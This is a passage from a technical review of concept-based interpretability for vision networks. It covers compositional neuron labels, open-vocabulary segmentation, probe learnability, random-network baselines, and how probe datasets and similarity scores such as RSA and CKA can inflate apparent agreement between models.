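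For the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet18 trained on Places365, labeled with 1,105 concepts from ADE20k, the average IoU rose from 0.059 with single-concept labels to 0.099 with formulas of up to ten concepts. One unit's best single label was "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. Its ten-concept formula, with an IoU of 0.17, includes pitches, tennis courts and baseball fields but excludes football fields. The unit seems to respond to sports grounds in general.

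A higher score is weak evidence by itself, because a search that allows formulas of up to ten concepts also includes every single concept, so the best score can hardly fall. The same problem affects the number of distinct labels. With single words, each label that appeared was shared by 2.61 units on average, so the layer had about 200 different labels. With formulas of up to three concepts, 97% of the labels belonged to only one unit. Mu and Andreas take this as a sign that the units are specialised, but there are more than a billion possible formulas of three concepts, so even two units that behave almost identically would rarely get the same one.

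Mu and Andreas's experiments with altered pictures are more convincing. One unit responds to water that isn't blue and contributes strongly to the answer "swimming hole". When they made the water in a picture blue, the network's answer changed to "grotto", and so did the answers of several other networks. Broden has no label for water that isn't blue, so describing the unit with a single label could not have led to this test. But they picked the examples by hand, so the results don't show how often a formula correctly predicts what a network will do.

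Formulas also can't describe everything that a person would recognise. Mu and Andreas inspected 128 units and judged that 88 had learned a meaningful combination of concepts. For 28 of those 88, the concepts in the formula shared a visual feature but were unrelated in meaning. For example, the unit with the formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" detects vertical rails, for which Broden has no label.

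The curve detectors described in *Zoom In* are even harder to match with labels. Broden has no obvious label for a curve, and a formula that lists wheels, plates and arches wouldn't fit well either. The label for a wheel covers the whole wheel, while a curve detector is active along part of the rim. Combining labels for whole objects can't isolate the thin strips along their edges.

### What the weaker activations add

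Both methods use only a unit's strongest 0.5% of activations. La Rosa and colleagues instead sorted each unit's non-zero activations into five ranges, from weakest to strongest, and searched for a three-concept formula for each range. In the ResNet18, weaker activations tended to match general things such as buildings and sky, and stronger ones tended to match more specific objects. One unit responded to streets in all five ranges, but in increasingly specific settings as the activation rose.

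Including the weaker ranges also raises the share of units that seem to have several unrelated meanings. Mu and Andreas estimated this share at 31% for the strongest activations, while La Rosa and colleagues estimated about 85% across all five ranges, although they stress that this is a subjective judgment.

The weaker activations affect the network's predictions. Removing one range at a time changed between 9.7% and 13.8% of the predictions, compared with 12.9% when only the top 0.5% was removed. But the labels for the weakest range are poor evidence about the network, because they were usually unions of colours, such as "black OR blue OR grey", and untrained networks got the same kind of label in every range.

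A wide range can score well by chance, so a score that would be excellent for a narrow range may be meaningless for a wide one. If a third of the pixels are active at random and a union of colours covers half of them all, the two overlap on a sixth of the pixels and together cover two thirds. That gives an IoU of 0.25, close to the average of 0.27 for the weakest range.

La Rosa and colleagues considered whether region size also explains why wider ranges get more colour labels and narrower ones more object labels. They argue that it doesn't, partly because colours and objects have similar average areas. This argument seems weak because the IoU depends on how much of the whole dataset a concept covers. Eleven colours divide all the pixels, and hundreds of objects can't each cover a comparable share, so the average areas can only be similar within the pictures where a concept appears.

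Their other argument is better. They compared equal-sized ranges of the strongest and weakest activations, and the mix of labels still differed. Size alone can't explain the difference, so the strength of a unit's response seems to matter too.

### Labels drawn by another model

Outlining every new concept by hand would take a lot of work. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, used a segmentation model called CAT-Seg instead. A researcher gives it a list of words, and it assigns the most likely one to each pixel. The search for formulas then works as before. The vocabulary is open because the researcher can add a word without anyone relabeling the images.

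They tested it on the 512 units of a ResNet18 trained on scenes, using the images and concept names of ADE20k so that only the outlines differed from the human version. The two versions shared 86%, 91%, 82%, 70% and 56% of their labels across the five activation ranges, from weakest to strongest. Changing the outlines therefore changed 44% of the labels for the strongest activations.

The average IoU in that range was 0.079 with the model's outlines and 0.070 with the human ones. This small difference doesn't show which labels are right, because a unit can fit a mistaken outline well.

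Some of the changes are minor, such as "cdplayer" becoming "videoplayer". Others are mistakes by the segmentation model, which often marked vertical tanks as arcade machines. La Rosa and Gilpin found that differences in granularity affected 12% of the concepts. For 4% of all concepts, a broader word from WordNet (a database of how word meanings are related) could cover both labels. For the other 8%, the two labels, such as traffic light and road, appeared together in more than three quarters of the relevant pictures.

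In another 17%, the two concepts appeared together in more than half of the pictures, and in 19% they rarely or never did. Granularity in this narrow sense therefore accounts for only about a quarter of the mismatches. The experiment did not measure how many labels would change if a second group of people outlined the same pictures.

Choosing the words freely has a clearer advantage for a specialised network. La Rosa and Gilpin studied a ResNet50 trained to recognise bird species. With ADE20k's pictures and human labels, the concepts that best fit its strongest activations included "pool table", with an IoU of 0.328, and "car", with 0.22. Both scores are far above 0.04, though neither concept helps to tell birds apart. When the explanations instead used bird pictures and a list that included species, colours and body parts, 100 participants rated their relevance at 4.30 out of 5, compared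 with 1.51 for the explanations based on ADE20k. Some of that gap probably comes from the list itself, since people will tend to find bird words relevant to a bird classifier.

A coarse label can also get good ratings because it is hard to reject. Another segmentation model, with a fixed vocabulary, often gave labels such as "bird" or "animal". Participants rated its explanations higher than the open-vocabulary ones for matching the pictures (3.83 against 3.32) but much lower for relevance (2.59).

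### Do open vocabularies remove the problem?

Open-vocabulary segmentation models remove the fixed word list, but the concepts found still depend on which words a researcher tries. One unit in the scene network had the explanation "trade name, brand name, brand, marque" until La Rosa and Gilpin noticed that it seemed to respond to shop windows. They added the missing words, and the IoU rose. They argue that a bad suggestion does no harm, because the search discards words that fit worse. This is mostly right, but the segmentation model assigns each pixel only one word from each list, so a new word can take pixels from the old ones and change the scores of other units too.

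The images still limit which concepts can be found. If the bird network has a unit that responds more strongly to cars than to any bird, adding "car" to the list won't reveal this when the pictures show only birds, because there are no cars to outline. Probing with ADE20k might reveal it, but would also produce labels like "pool table".

The labelling model also misses some concepts. La Rosa and Gilpin point out that segmentation researchers have paid little attention to patterns, although they matter for explaining networks. A researcher can type "vertical rails", but this won't help much if the segmentation model can't outline them.

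### From colours to objects

Early layers of vision networks are often said to detect colours and textures, and later layers to detect parts and objects. This pattern could partly be an effect of the labels, since Broden sorts everything into a few such categories. Zhou and colleagues provide some evidence against this from an AlexNet trained on scenes. People described the image patches that activated each unit most, using their own words instead of Broden's list, and other raters checked the descriptions. The table counts the units with accepted descriptions by type, and leaves out materials and two of the five layers.

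| | Layer 1 | Layer 3 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units with an accepted description | 57 of 96 | 247 of 384 | 194 of 256 |
| Colour | 36 | 44 | 12 |
| Texture | 19 | 64 | 23 |
| Part | 0 | 13 | 16 |
| Object | 2 | 109 | 114 |
| Scene | 0 | 15 | 21 |
| Raters who accepted the human description | 82% | 83% | 91% |
| Raters who accepted Network Dissection's label | 37% | 54% | 71% |

Colours make up 63% of the described units in the first layer and 6% in the last, while objects go from 4% to 59%. A few wrong labels can't explain a trend this strong. But Network Dissection's labels are least reliable in the early layers, where raters accepted only 26% of them for texture units. Its mistakes can also put a unit in the wrong category. It gave one fourth-layer unit that responds to a pattern the object label "crosswalk", and gave another unit in that layer, which people called "windows", the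 texture label "chequered".

Vision transformers are a useful further test because their first layer can combine information from the whole image. Convolutional networks process only small patches in their first layer, which almost forces them to start with simple features. Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024) note in *CoSy* that compositional explanations need outlines and mainly apply to convolutional units, so they don't suit transformers well. In *From Colors to Classes*, Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025) therefore used CLIP-Dissect, with 20,000 common English words as the possible labels. They labelled neurons in all 12 layers of four transformers, using Broden and ImageNet's validation images.

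Colours were again the main category in the first layer and almost disappeared by the last. Textures and materials were most common in the early and middle layers, and objects, animals and plants in the late ones. The number of different labels per layer roughly doubled, from fewer than 100. The order was much the same in a ResNet-50.

The range of words is unlikely to explain the early colours. Only 45 of the 1,450 words that the method ended up using were colours, about 3%, yet "green" alone was the label of 19 neurons in the first layer of one transformer. The late layers are less clear. Objects and living or natural things make up nearly half of the 1,450 words, so labels spread at random over those words would also produce many of them. (This is a rough check, because the 1,450 words are themselves a result of the labelling.)

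A measurement that doesn't use concept words supports the same order. Dorszewski and colleagues used another model to estimate how complex a person would find the five images that most activate each neuron. Complexity rose through the layers in three of the four transformers. In the fourth, DINOv2, it peaked in the middle layers, then fell and rose again. The measurement still depends on the probe images, which include Broden's plain textures. If the set contained only busy photographs, the top images for a "green" neuron would look more complex.

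The labels also change when the network changes but the images and words stay the same. After the researchers trained three of the transformers further to classify blood cells, colour and texture labels became more common and object labels less common. One would expect this if the labels reflect what the networks use, since colour and shape matter most for that task.

The researchers kept only the neurons whose labels scored above the average for their own layer, about 310 to 330 of the 768 in every layer. They acknowledge that this hides differences between layers, which makes it harder to tell whether some layers are easier to describe than others. They also chose the categories subjectively and used two chatbots to help sort the words, although they expect their main conclusions to hold with a different sorting.

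CLIP-Dissect may also miss some simple features, because CLIP rates how well a word fits a whole picture. Almost every photograph contains curved edges, so "curve" would distinguish the pictures that activate a curve detector much less well than "green" distinguishes pictures of grass. Early layers could therefore contain many curve and edge detectors that get no reliable label, or that get the name of a colour or texture that happens to be common in their top images. A better way to find them would be to run the method on drawings that vary only in the angle and curvature of a line, with words for those angles and curves.

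## How does ease of learning affect which concepts seem present and shared?

Even with a suitable label, some concepts are much harder to read from a network's activations than others. Concept learnability is how well a simple classifier, called a concept probe, can predict a concept from a network's features. Researchers usually treat a successful probe as evidence about the model. *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data* (2023) states that if a linear probe can separate images of a concept from unrelated images in a hidden layer, the model has probably learned the concept.

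Ease of learning also affects which concepts seem universal. If almost any set of features can predict a concept, every model will seem to have it. A concept that is hard to learn may seem absent or unstable even in models that use it.

### Normalized average precision

Ramaswamy and colleagues measured learnability using normalized average precision. To calculate it, we rank the test images by the probe's output and move a cut-off down the ranking. At each cut-off, recall is the share of the concept's images that lie above it, and precision is the share of the images above it that show the concept. Average precision is the mean precision as recall goes from 0 to 1, so we don't have to choose a single cut-off.

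Precision depends on the base rate, though. For a probe with recall $r$ and false-positive rate $f$ (the share of images without the concept that it wrongly accepts), and a concept with base rate $b$,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\,b}{r\,b + f\,(1-b)}$$

Suppose a probe finds half of the images that show the concept and wrongly accepts 1% of the others:

| Base rate | Precision |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 85% |
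| 1 in 200 | 20% |
| 1 in 365 | 12% |

The probe is equally good in all three rows. Without a correction, a common concept such as "wall" would look easier to learn than a rare one such as "shower", even if the network separated both equally well. Normalized average precision therefore uses the same base rate $b$ for everything being compared. Ramaswamy and colleagues set it to 1/365 to compare Broden's concepts with the 365 classes of Places365. They set it to 1/200 for CUB, a dataset of 200 bird species with labels for the birds' attributes. Random guessing scores about the same as the base rate, which is 0.27% in the first case and 0.5% for CUB.

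At such low base rates, a probe can separate the images well and still get a low score. The probe in the example would have an AUC of about 95% if its outputs followed two normal distributions of equal width. This may be partly why the concept vectors for ADE20k and Pascal had high AUCs, although that experiment covered only 32 fairly common concepts.

### Are concepts harder to learn than classes?

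Ramaswamy and colleagues scored the concepts by running a ResNet18 trained on ImageNet over the probe images and fitting a logistic regression to its final features. They took the class scores from the models whose predictions they wanted to explain.

| | Median normalized average precision |
|---|---|
| Broden concepts | 7.6% |
| Places365 scene classes | 37.5% |
| Bird attributes | 2.3% |
| Bird species | 65.9% |

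They also checked the concepts in explanations from Interpretable Basis Decomposition, a method that splits a prediction into a weighted sum of concept vectors and a remainder. The class "bathroom" scored 43.3%. The five concepts with the largest weights in its explanation all scored lower, meaning they were harder to learn than the class. They were toilet (39.9%), shower (18.8%), countertop (12.6%), bathtub (11.1%) and screen door (9.6%). Across ten randomly chosen classes, 36 of the 50 concepts were harder to learn than the class they were supposed to explain.

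Ramaswamy and colleagues see this as a problem because explaining "bathroom" with "bathtub" suggests that the network recognises the bathtub first and infers the room from it. If the network is better at recognising bathrooms than bathtubs, it is probably using something else to identify the room. They conclude that a correct explanation needs learnable concepts, though learnability alone doesn't make it correct. They recommend using only concepts that are easier to learn than the classes.

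This argument has a gap, because several weak cues can add up to a strong one. Suppose a network has crude detectors for three concepts, and each is active in 50% of bathrooms and 5% of other scenes, independently of the others. If one image in 365 shows a bathroom, a single active detector raises the probability of a bathroom to only 2.7%, but three active detectors raise it to 73%. A network can therefore recognise a class better than any of the concepts it relies on. (Real cues overlap, so the gain would usually be smaller.)

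The comparison also favours the scene classes, because the scene classifier's training adjusted all of its layers to recognise scenes, while the concepts got only a new final classifier on top of features learned for another task. Ramaswamy and colleagues found no significant difference when they used features from a Places365 network instead, so the choice of ImageNet probably doesn't explain the result. But neither network was trained to recognise concepts such as countertops. A fairer test would fit the same kind of probe to scene classes, using as few images as the concepts have.

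Some of the low scores may come from the dataset:

- **Few samples.** The study included every concept with more than ten positive images. If the researchers split the data as they did in the swap experiment, a concept with eleven images had about seven for training and two for testing.
- **Small objects.** A ResNet18 averages its last activation maps over a grid that normally has 49 cells. An object that fills one cell contributes about 2% of that average.
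- **Noisy labels.** Broden has both "countertop" and "work surface". If annotators used the two words for similar things, a probe can lose points for a sensible answer.

People also had trouble reproducing the labels. When Ramaswamy and colleagues gave crowdworkers a list of eight concepts, the workers found on average 71.7% of the labelled concepts in a picture. With a list of 32 concepts, they found 56.8%. Carelessness may explain some of the misses, but they suggest that a perfect score isn't a realistic standard.

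With so few test images, a concept can also score highly by luck. The explanation for "indoor store" includes "shanties", which scored 72.5%, and "shelf", which scored 4.2%. The class scored 20.4%, so the recommended rule would keep "shanties" and drop "shelf", even though the network seems unlikely to use shanties to recognise shops.

Fixing the base rate at 1 in 200 makes the comparison with species fair, but it understates how useful a bird attribute is in the pictures where the explanation applies. The 112 attributes in the study are each typical of at least ten of the 200 species, so most are probably much more common than 1 in 200. A probe with 50% recall and a 5% false-positive rate has 71% precision for an attribute that one bird in five has, but only 4.8% at the fixed base rate.

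### What can a probe find in an untrained network?

An untrained network has random weights, so it can't have learned any concept. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) fitted linear probes to untrained AlexNet and ResNet-50 networks. Each image showed one object with one of ten shapes, one of ten colours and one of ten textures. The probes classified each property into one of seven values, so guessing would be right 14.3% of the time.

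Probes could decode colour perfectly from AlexNet's last convolutional layer and from ResNet-50. They decoded shape less accurately and texture least accurately, but both well above chance. Another set of images showed a large letter made of small copies of a different letter. From the untrained AlexNet, a probe could identify either letter more than 60% of the time, against a chance level of 4.3%. With ResNet-50, accuracy was about 25%.

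A probe can detect colour in an untrained network because random filters still respond differently to red and blue pixels, and the probe only has to learn which responses go with which colour. If we probed ten untrained networks this way, we would find colour in all ten and might call it universal.

Correcting for chance doesn't solve this. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) uses a correction that puts questions with different numbers of answers on one scale. For accuracy $a$ and chance accuracy $c$, the corrected score is

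$$a' = \max\left(0, \frac{a-c}{1-c}\right)$$

An accuracy of 60% becomes 0.2 for a question with two answers and 0.5 for one with five. This makes the concepts easier to compare, but the untrained AlexNet would still score about 0.58 on the letters.

A better baseline is an untrained network of the same design, probed with the same images and labels. Using it can reverse a conclusion. When Hermann and Lampinen trained networks to recognise one of three properties, the other two generally became harder to decode than before training, but stayed above chance. If colour was one of those two, a researcher who looked only at the trained network might conclude that it had learned colour, when training had weakened the colour information. In another experiment, shape and colour each predicted the right answer perfectly. Colour was almost perfectly decodable from the trained AlexNet, but shape was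 less decodable from some layers than in the untrained network.

The baseline has limits too. If colour is perfectly decodable before training, the score can't rise, so it doesn't show whether the trained network uses colour. The images were also artificial and very clean. An untrained network would probably do much worse on bathtubs in photographs of real rooms, but Ramaswamy and colleagues didn't test one, so we can't tell how much of Broden's 7.6% depends on training.

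Random networks can also pass tests that don't involve fitting a probe to labels. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on language models. In many settings, features from randomly initialised models got interpretability scores similar to those from trained models. They recommend using randomised baselines routinely.

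### Does an accurate probe detect its concept?

A probe can also succeed by detecting something that usually appears with the concept. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) tested this in *Probing the Probes*, using a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They chose 148 kinds of object from Broden, each of which appears in at least 150 images and covers at least 1% of the image area. They trained each probe on 50 images with the object and 50 without it, and normally tested it on 100 of each, so guessing would be right half the time.

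For every object, they then built a second probe that never saw the object during training:

1. Fit a standard probe for, say, "horse".
2. Run it on further images without horses, and collect 50 that it wrongly classifies as horses.
3. Fit a new probe that separates these false positives from ordinary images without horses.
4. Test the new probe on real images with and without horses.

The standard probes were right 81% of the time on average and the new ones 74%. The two kinds of probe also produced similar concept vectors, with an average cosine of 0.62. For comparison, the vectors for "sink" and "toilet" had a cosine of 0.44. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that standard probes depend heavily on spurious correlations, such as pasture in pictures of horses.

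The cosine is weaker evidence than it looks. The second probe learns from images that the first one scored highly, so it would tend to point in a similar direction whatever the first probe had detected. Some of the false positives could also show the object itself, if Broden's labels missed it, or something very similar, such as a truck for "car". The second probe could then learn much of the intended concept.

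Their test avoids this problem by keeping the object in each test image but replacing the background with a random picture that doesn't contain that object.

| Kind of probe | Accuracy on normal images | Accuracy with new backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 82.9% | 55.1% |
| Standard, with equal weights at all positions | 84.8% | 57.1% |
| Fitted to object outlines | 63.3% | 59.0% |
| Fitted to object outlines, with equal weights at all positions | 72.8% | 60.7% |

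The standard probes lost most of their advantage over guessing. The altered pictures look unnatural, which may have disrupted the network's processing, but the outline-based probe in the third row lost only about 4 percentage points on them. Unnatural pictures alone probably don't explain the standard probes' loss of almost 28 points. The outline-based probes weren't very accurate to begin with, so none of these methods reliably detected an object regardless of its surroundings.

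Maps of the image regions that each probe relied on suggest that the standard "car" probe often responded to wheels and stretches of road. The standard "building" probe often relied on the upper corners of the image, possibly to detect sky. On average, only 16% of the standard probes' positive evidence came from inside the object's outline, compared with 23% for the outline-based probes.

The probes were still somewhat useful. Moving the network's activations along the "dog" vector raised the predicted probability of dog breeds about 70% of the time, compared with about 50% for most unrelated classes. The vectors seem to mix the concept with its usual surroundings.

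The number of training images also matters. With 50 images of each kind, the layer has far more activation values than images, and a linear probe could separate the training images perfectly for all 148 objects. Perfect separation is therefore weak evidence about the network. Accuracy on new images kept improving as the researchers increased the training set from 10 to 250 images of each kind, which supports the suspicion that some concepts in Broden are hard to learn only because they have too few images.

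These results also complicate the advice to use only learnable concepts. A probe might score well on "toilet" because it recognises bathrooms, in which case the scene class explains the score. Choosing concepts by their scores could therefore favour those with the most typical surroundings. Similarly, if ten models all have an accurate "car" probe, the models may share only an ability to recognise roads. Testing each probe on cars in unusual places would help show whether it detects cars or roads.

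### Can a model use a concept that is hard to see?

In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small networks that learned an easy and a hard concept equally well. The inputs were lists of 32 zeros and ones. The easy task was to report one entry of the list, and the hard task was to say whether the sum of four other entries was odd. The networks did both tasks perfectly on new lists.

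The researchers then measured how much of the variation in the last hidden layer each answer explained. For a feature $f$, this is

$$R_f^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert W f(x) - \phi(x) \rVert^2\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \phi(x) \rVert^2\right]}$$

where $\phi(x)$ is the list of activations for input $x$ with the average subtracted, and $W f(x)$ is the best linear prediction of it from the answer alone. In an example of this experiment from Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, the easy answer explained over 50% of the variation and the hard one only about 5%.

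The network did use the weaker signal. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann could flip the hard answer without changing the easy one, and vice versa, by adding a vector to the activations. Flipping the hard answer took a smaller vector because its two values were closer together.

A linear probe on this layer should find both features if it has enough examples, because the network uses a linear step to produce its answers. Other methods could well miss the hard feature. Most units in the layer responded to the easy feature, and even those with information about the hard feature tended to vary more with the easy one. A method that gives each unit a single label would probably name most of them after the easy feature. When the researchers kept only the two directions with the most variation, the easy feature could still be decoded, but accuracy on the hard one fell to chance. They expect sparse autoencoders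 to have a similar bias, because their training favors reproducing the largest variations.

Part of the gap arises because networks learn the easy feature first, and training them on the hard one first narrows it. Hard features can also take more than one form inside a network. To detect that exactly one of two inputs is on, a network can check for "at least one, but not both", or for "the first without the second, or the second without the first", and each version produces different activations. The gap disappeared when the researchers trained the hard feature first and counted the variation from every pattern of its inputs.

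Features present in 10% of the training examples also explained less variation than equally difficult ones present in 50%, although the networks computed both perfectly. A rare concept may therefore look weak in the model, besides having few images in the probe dataset.

In vision, the bias doesn't always favour the simpler feature, so ease of learning alone is a poor guide to how strongly a model will represent a concept. Lampinen and colleagues trained convolutional networks to report the colour, shape and texture of an object. Plain networks represented colour most strongly, as expected. ResNets, which have shortcuts that carry earlier activations forward, represented shape most strongly even though they learned colour first and shape last. With three objects in each picture, both kinds of network favoured colour and texture over shape, and simple properties over relations such as "same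 colour".

Fel, Béthune and colleagues (2024) studied natural photographs in *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity*, extracting 10,000 features from the second-to-last layer of an ImageNet ResNet-50. They called a feature complex if a linear probe could recover it only from late layers. Simple features included grass and sky colours, lines and blurred backgrounds, while complex ones included ears and structured objects. The network learned the simple features earlier, and the complex ones tended to matter less for its decisions. So methods that favour simple features may miss less in a real classifier than in the number experiments. But the study covered only one network, and a feature that rarely affects decisions could still be decisive for a few classes.

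Hard concepts can also make similar models look different. Hermann and Lampinen compared pairs of vision networks by correlating their similarity matrices. Pairs trained to recognise shape had an average similarity of 0.624. Pairs trained on texture, the harder task, averaged 0.408, which was lower than the 0.619 for untrained pairs.

*Representation biases* reports that networks trained on several hard tasks looked less like each other than like networks that had learned only easy tasks from the same inputs. Yet the networks trained on hard tasks all gave the same correct answers to the hard questions, which the other networks couldn't answer. A low similarity score can therefore mean that models represent the same concept in different ways. To find out whether models share a concept, researchers could fit a probe to each model, push the model's activations along the probe's direction, and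 check whether the models' answers change in the same way.

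## Can a probe dataset make models look more alike than they are?

Models can also look alike when they have little in common. Apparent universality is agreement between models that comes from the probe images, labels or scoring rather than from shared features. A short list of labels can cause it, because very different units get the same label. So can images in which two properties always appear together, or images so similar that almost any network would respond to them in the same way. Some similarity scores also rise with model size, whatever the images show.

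### How many labels would two models share by chance?

Suppose two models have 100 units each, and we label every unit by drawing a word at random. The labels then contain no information about the models. If there are $V$ equally likely words, the probability that a given word turns up at least once in one model is

$$p = 1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{V}\right)^{100}$$

and the probability that it turns up in both is $p^2$.

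| Possible labels | Different labels in each model | Labels in both models | Share of one model's labels that the other also has |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 19.9 | 19.8 | 99% |
| 100 | 63 | 40 | 63% |
| 1,000 | 95 | 9 | 10% |

If units were labeled at random from 20 possible labels, about 99% of the labels would turn up in both models. With 1,000 possible labels, only about 10% of the labels in one model would also appear in the other. No real method labels units at random, but the example illustrates why we can't interpret a claim like "these networks share 99% of their concepts" without knowing how many labels were possible.

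In practice some labels come up far more often than others. If a unit gets label $c$ with probability $q_c$ regardless of what its model has learned, and the two models have $n_A$ and $n_B$ labelled units, the expected number of shared labels is

$$E = \sum_c \left[1-(1-q_c)^{n_A}\right]\left[1-(1-q_c)^{n_B}\right]$$

A study that counts shared labels should report this chance baseline next to its result. The baseline can be high even when the vocabulary is large. If 20 popular words out of 1,000 account for 80% of the labels, two models with 100 units each will share about half of their labels by chance, compared with 10% when all the words are equally likely. Labels could become similarly concentrated with Pascal, where units with five different ADE20k labels all became "tvmonitor" detectors.

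Estimating $q_c$ is the difficult part. Taking it from the trained models' own labels would be a mistake, because if both models really do have many dog units, the baseline would attribute those units to chance. Untrained networks are again a better source, though an imperfect one, since the words that fit random units may differ from those a trained unit gets when nothing fits it well.

With 20 labels and 100 units, models would share so many labels by chance that counting shared labels can't reveal real similarity. Researchers could instead pair units by their activations, as Li and colleagues did, then check how often both units in a pair have the same label. Random labels would match in only 5% of pairs, which is low enough for a real effect to be detectable.

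### When two properties always appear together

Pairing units by their activations doesn't help if the properties the units respond to always appear together in the images, as with the detectors for fur and for dogs' bodies. Labels have the same problem. If every blue region in a probe dataset is sky, and all the sky is blue, a unit for blue in one model and a unit for sky in another are active on the same pixels and get the same label. If the models sort whole images by these properties, their similarity matrices will match too.

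Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022), in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, tested how badly a probe dataset can distort a comparison of whole networks. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) records how far apart each pair of images is in a network's activation space, then correlates these distances with those from another network or a brain.

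One network was trained on the original CIFAR-10 images, which show ten kinds of object. Others were trained on copies of the images with a single added pixel whose position indicated the class. These other networks classified perfectly when the pixel was there and performed near chance without it, so they had learned almost nothing about the objects.

In one version, the researchers placed the pixels so that classes the normal network treated as similar had pixels close together. On images with the pixels, the RSA score between this pixel network and the normal one was about as high as between two normally trained networks. The score was much lower when the pixel positions were unrelated or oppositely related to the normal network's distances. On images without the pixels, all the pixel networks scored low.

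Dujmović and colleagues use the term "mimic effect" for a high similarity score between systems that work differently. They also found the effect when they compared networks with recordings from macaque visual cortex. A network that relied entirely on a small patch in each picture matched the recordings as well as a network trained on ordinary photographs did.

These experiments are contrived because the researchers copied the layout of the pixels or patches from the distances they wanted to match. Ordinary photographs are unlikely to contain such a convenient signal. A further experiment partly answers this objection. The researchers took images in six categories and placed the pixels using only the way the categories group together, with animate things near each other and, among those, faces near other faces. A pixel network then matched human brain recordings as well as a normally trained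 network did, and significantly better than it did with random positions.

Real image sets have this kind of grouping. Cats resemble dogs more than they resemble aeroplanes in shape, and probably also in colour and texture. A model that uses only texture could therefore arrange the categories much like a model that uses only shape.

Dujmović and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't show whether such confounds explain the similarities in existing studies. A later workshop paper, *Inferring DNN-Brain Alignment Using Representational Similarity Analyses Can Be Problematic* (Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues, 2024), argues that the confounds likely exist in current and past datasets, and that researchers should alter images to remove them. This seems like good advice, but showing that a particular finding is wrong would require identifying the confound behind it, and a set of natural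 photographs contains many candidates.

The score can also change with the images even when both systems stay the same. Dujmović and colleagues call this a modulation effect. In a simple simulation, two systems compared images using two measured features, one by straight-line distance and the other by angle. Their similarity tables correlated strongly for a set of birds and bicycles, where images that were far apart also happened to lie at different angles, but weakly for a set of dogs and aeroplanes.

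Real models show a milder effect. In *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025), replacing ImageNet images with CIFAR-10 images changed the grouping of self-supervised models (which learn without class labels) but not that of supervised models. So the choice of probe dataset can affect some comparisons and not others.

### Similarity that is already in the pixels

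Two networks can also look alike because both preserve similarities already present among the images. Two nearly identical photographs of a beach will produce nearly identical activations in almost any network, including an untrained one.

This affects centred kernel alignment (CKA), one of the most common scores for comparing networks. It starts from a similarity matrix for each model over the same $n$ images. In the simplest version, each entry multiplies the two images' activations unit by unit and adds up the results. For matrices $K$ and $L$,

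$$\text{CKA}(K,L) = \frac{\text{HSIC}(K,L)}{\sqrt{\text{HSIC}(K,K)\,\text{HSIC}(L,L)}}, \qquad \text{HSIC}(K,L) = \frac{\text{tr}(KHLH)}{(n-1)^2}$$

Here HSIC is the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion, $H$ centres each matrix by subtracting its row and column averages, and the trace, tr, sums the products of the centred matrices' matching entries. CKA is therefore the cosine similarity between the two centred matrices, and it reaches 1 when they are proportional.

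The images can raise this score. Suppose each model's table is the sum of a part proportional to the similarities between the pixels and a part unrelated to the pixels or to the other model. If the pixel part accounts for 90% of the sum of squared entries in both tables, the CKA is 0.9, although the models have nothing else in common.

Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, found an extreme case in the first layer of ResNet18s, using 20 images from CIFAR-10. They made two random networks by adding large random numbers to every weight of a trained one. The similarity score (CKA) was higher between these two random networks (0.99) than between the trained network and a version of it with further training on CIFAR-10 (0.95).

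Their correction computes a similarity matrix $K^0$ from the pixels, finds the multiple of it that best predicts each model's matrix, and subtracts it:

$$K' = K - \hat{\alpha}K^0$$

They then make a small adjustment to keep the matrices mathematically valid and calculate CKA from what remains. The random pair's score fell to 0.43 and the related pair's to 0.72, so the related pair scored higher, as one would expect.

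A larger test compared a ResNet18 trained on ImageNet with 50 ResNet18s trained on CIFAR-10. The table gives the share of these 50 pairs that scored significantly higher than pairs of random networks. The researchers made the random networks by adding noise to the ImageNet network's weights or shuffling them.

| Block of layers | CKA, against noisy weights | CKA, against shuffled weights | Corrected CKA, against noisy weights | Corrected CKA, against shuffled weights |
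|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 94% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 0% | 28% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| 6 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| 7 and 8 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The correction makes a large difference in the third and fourth blocks and almost none after that. Cui and colleagues suggest that the deep layers may really differ, because ImageNet and CIFAR-10 have different classes. They also say that in deep layers the effect of the pixels may no longer add to the rest of the table, in which case subtraction can't remove it. The correction's small effect in deep layers is a serious limit for research on concepts, since objects and scenes mostly appear there.

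Subtracting the previous layer's similarities instead of pixel similarities helps in the deep blocks, but it removes everything the earlier layers contributed. Subtracting pixel similarities has a similar problem. If two models both represent colour, and images with similar colours have similar pixels, it removes part of a concept the models share. Corrected scores could therefore be too low.

The correction also made little difference to how well CKA tracks networks' behaviour. Cui and colleagues checked whether networks with similar activations also had similar accuracy on distorted images. The average rank correlation was 0.139 with ordinary CKA and 0.145 with the corrected version. The correction seems useful for recognising random networks, but much less useful for predicting how trained ones will behave.

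### Scores that rise with the size of the models

Models can look more alike than they are for reasons unrelated to what the images show. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that more capable models converge on a shared representation, even when one model processes images and another processes text. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that much of the evidence for the hypothesis depended on the width and depth of the models.

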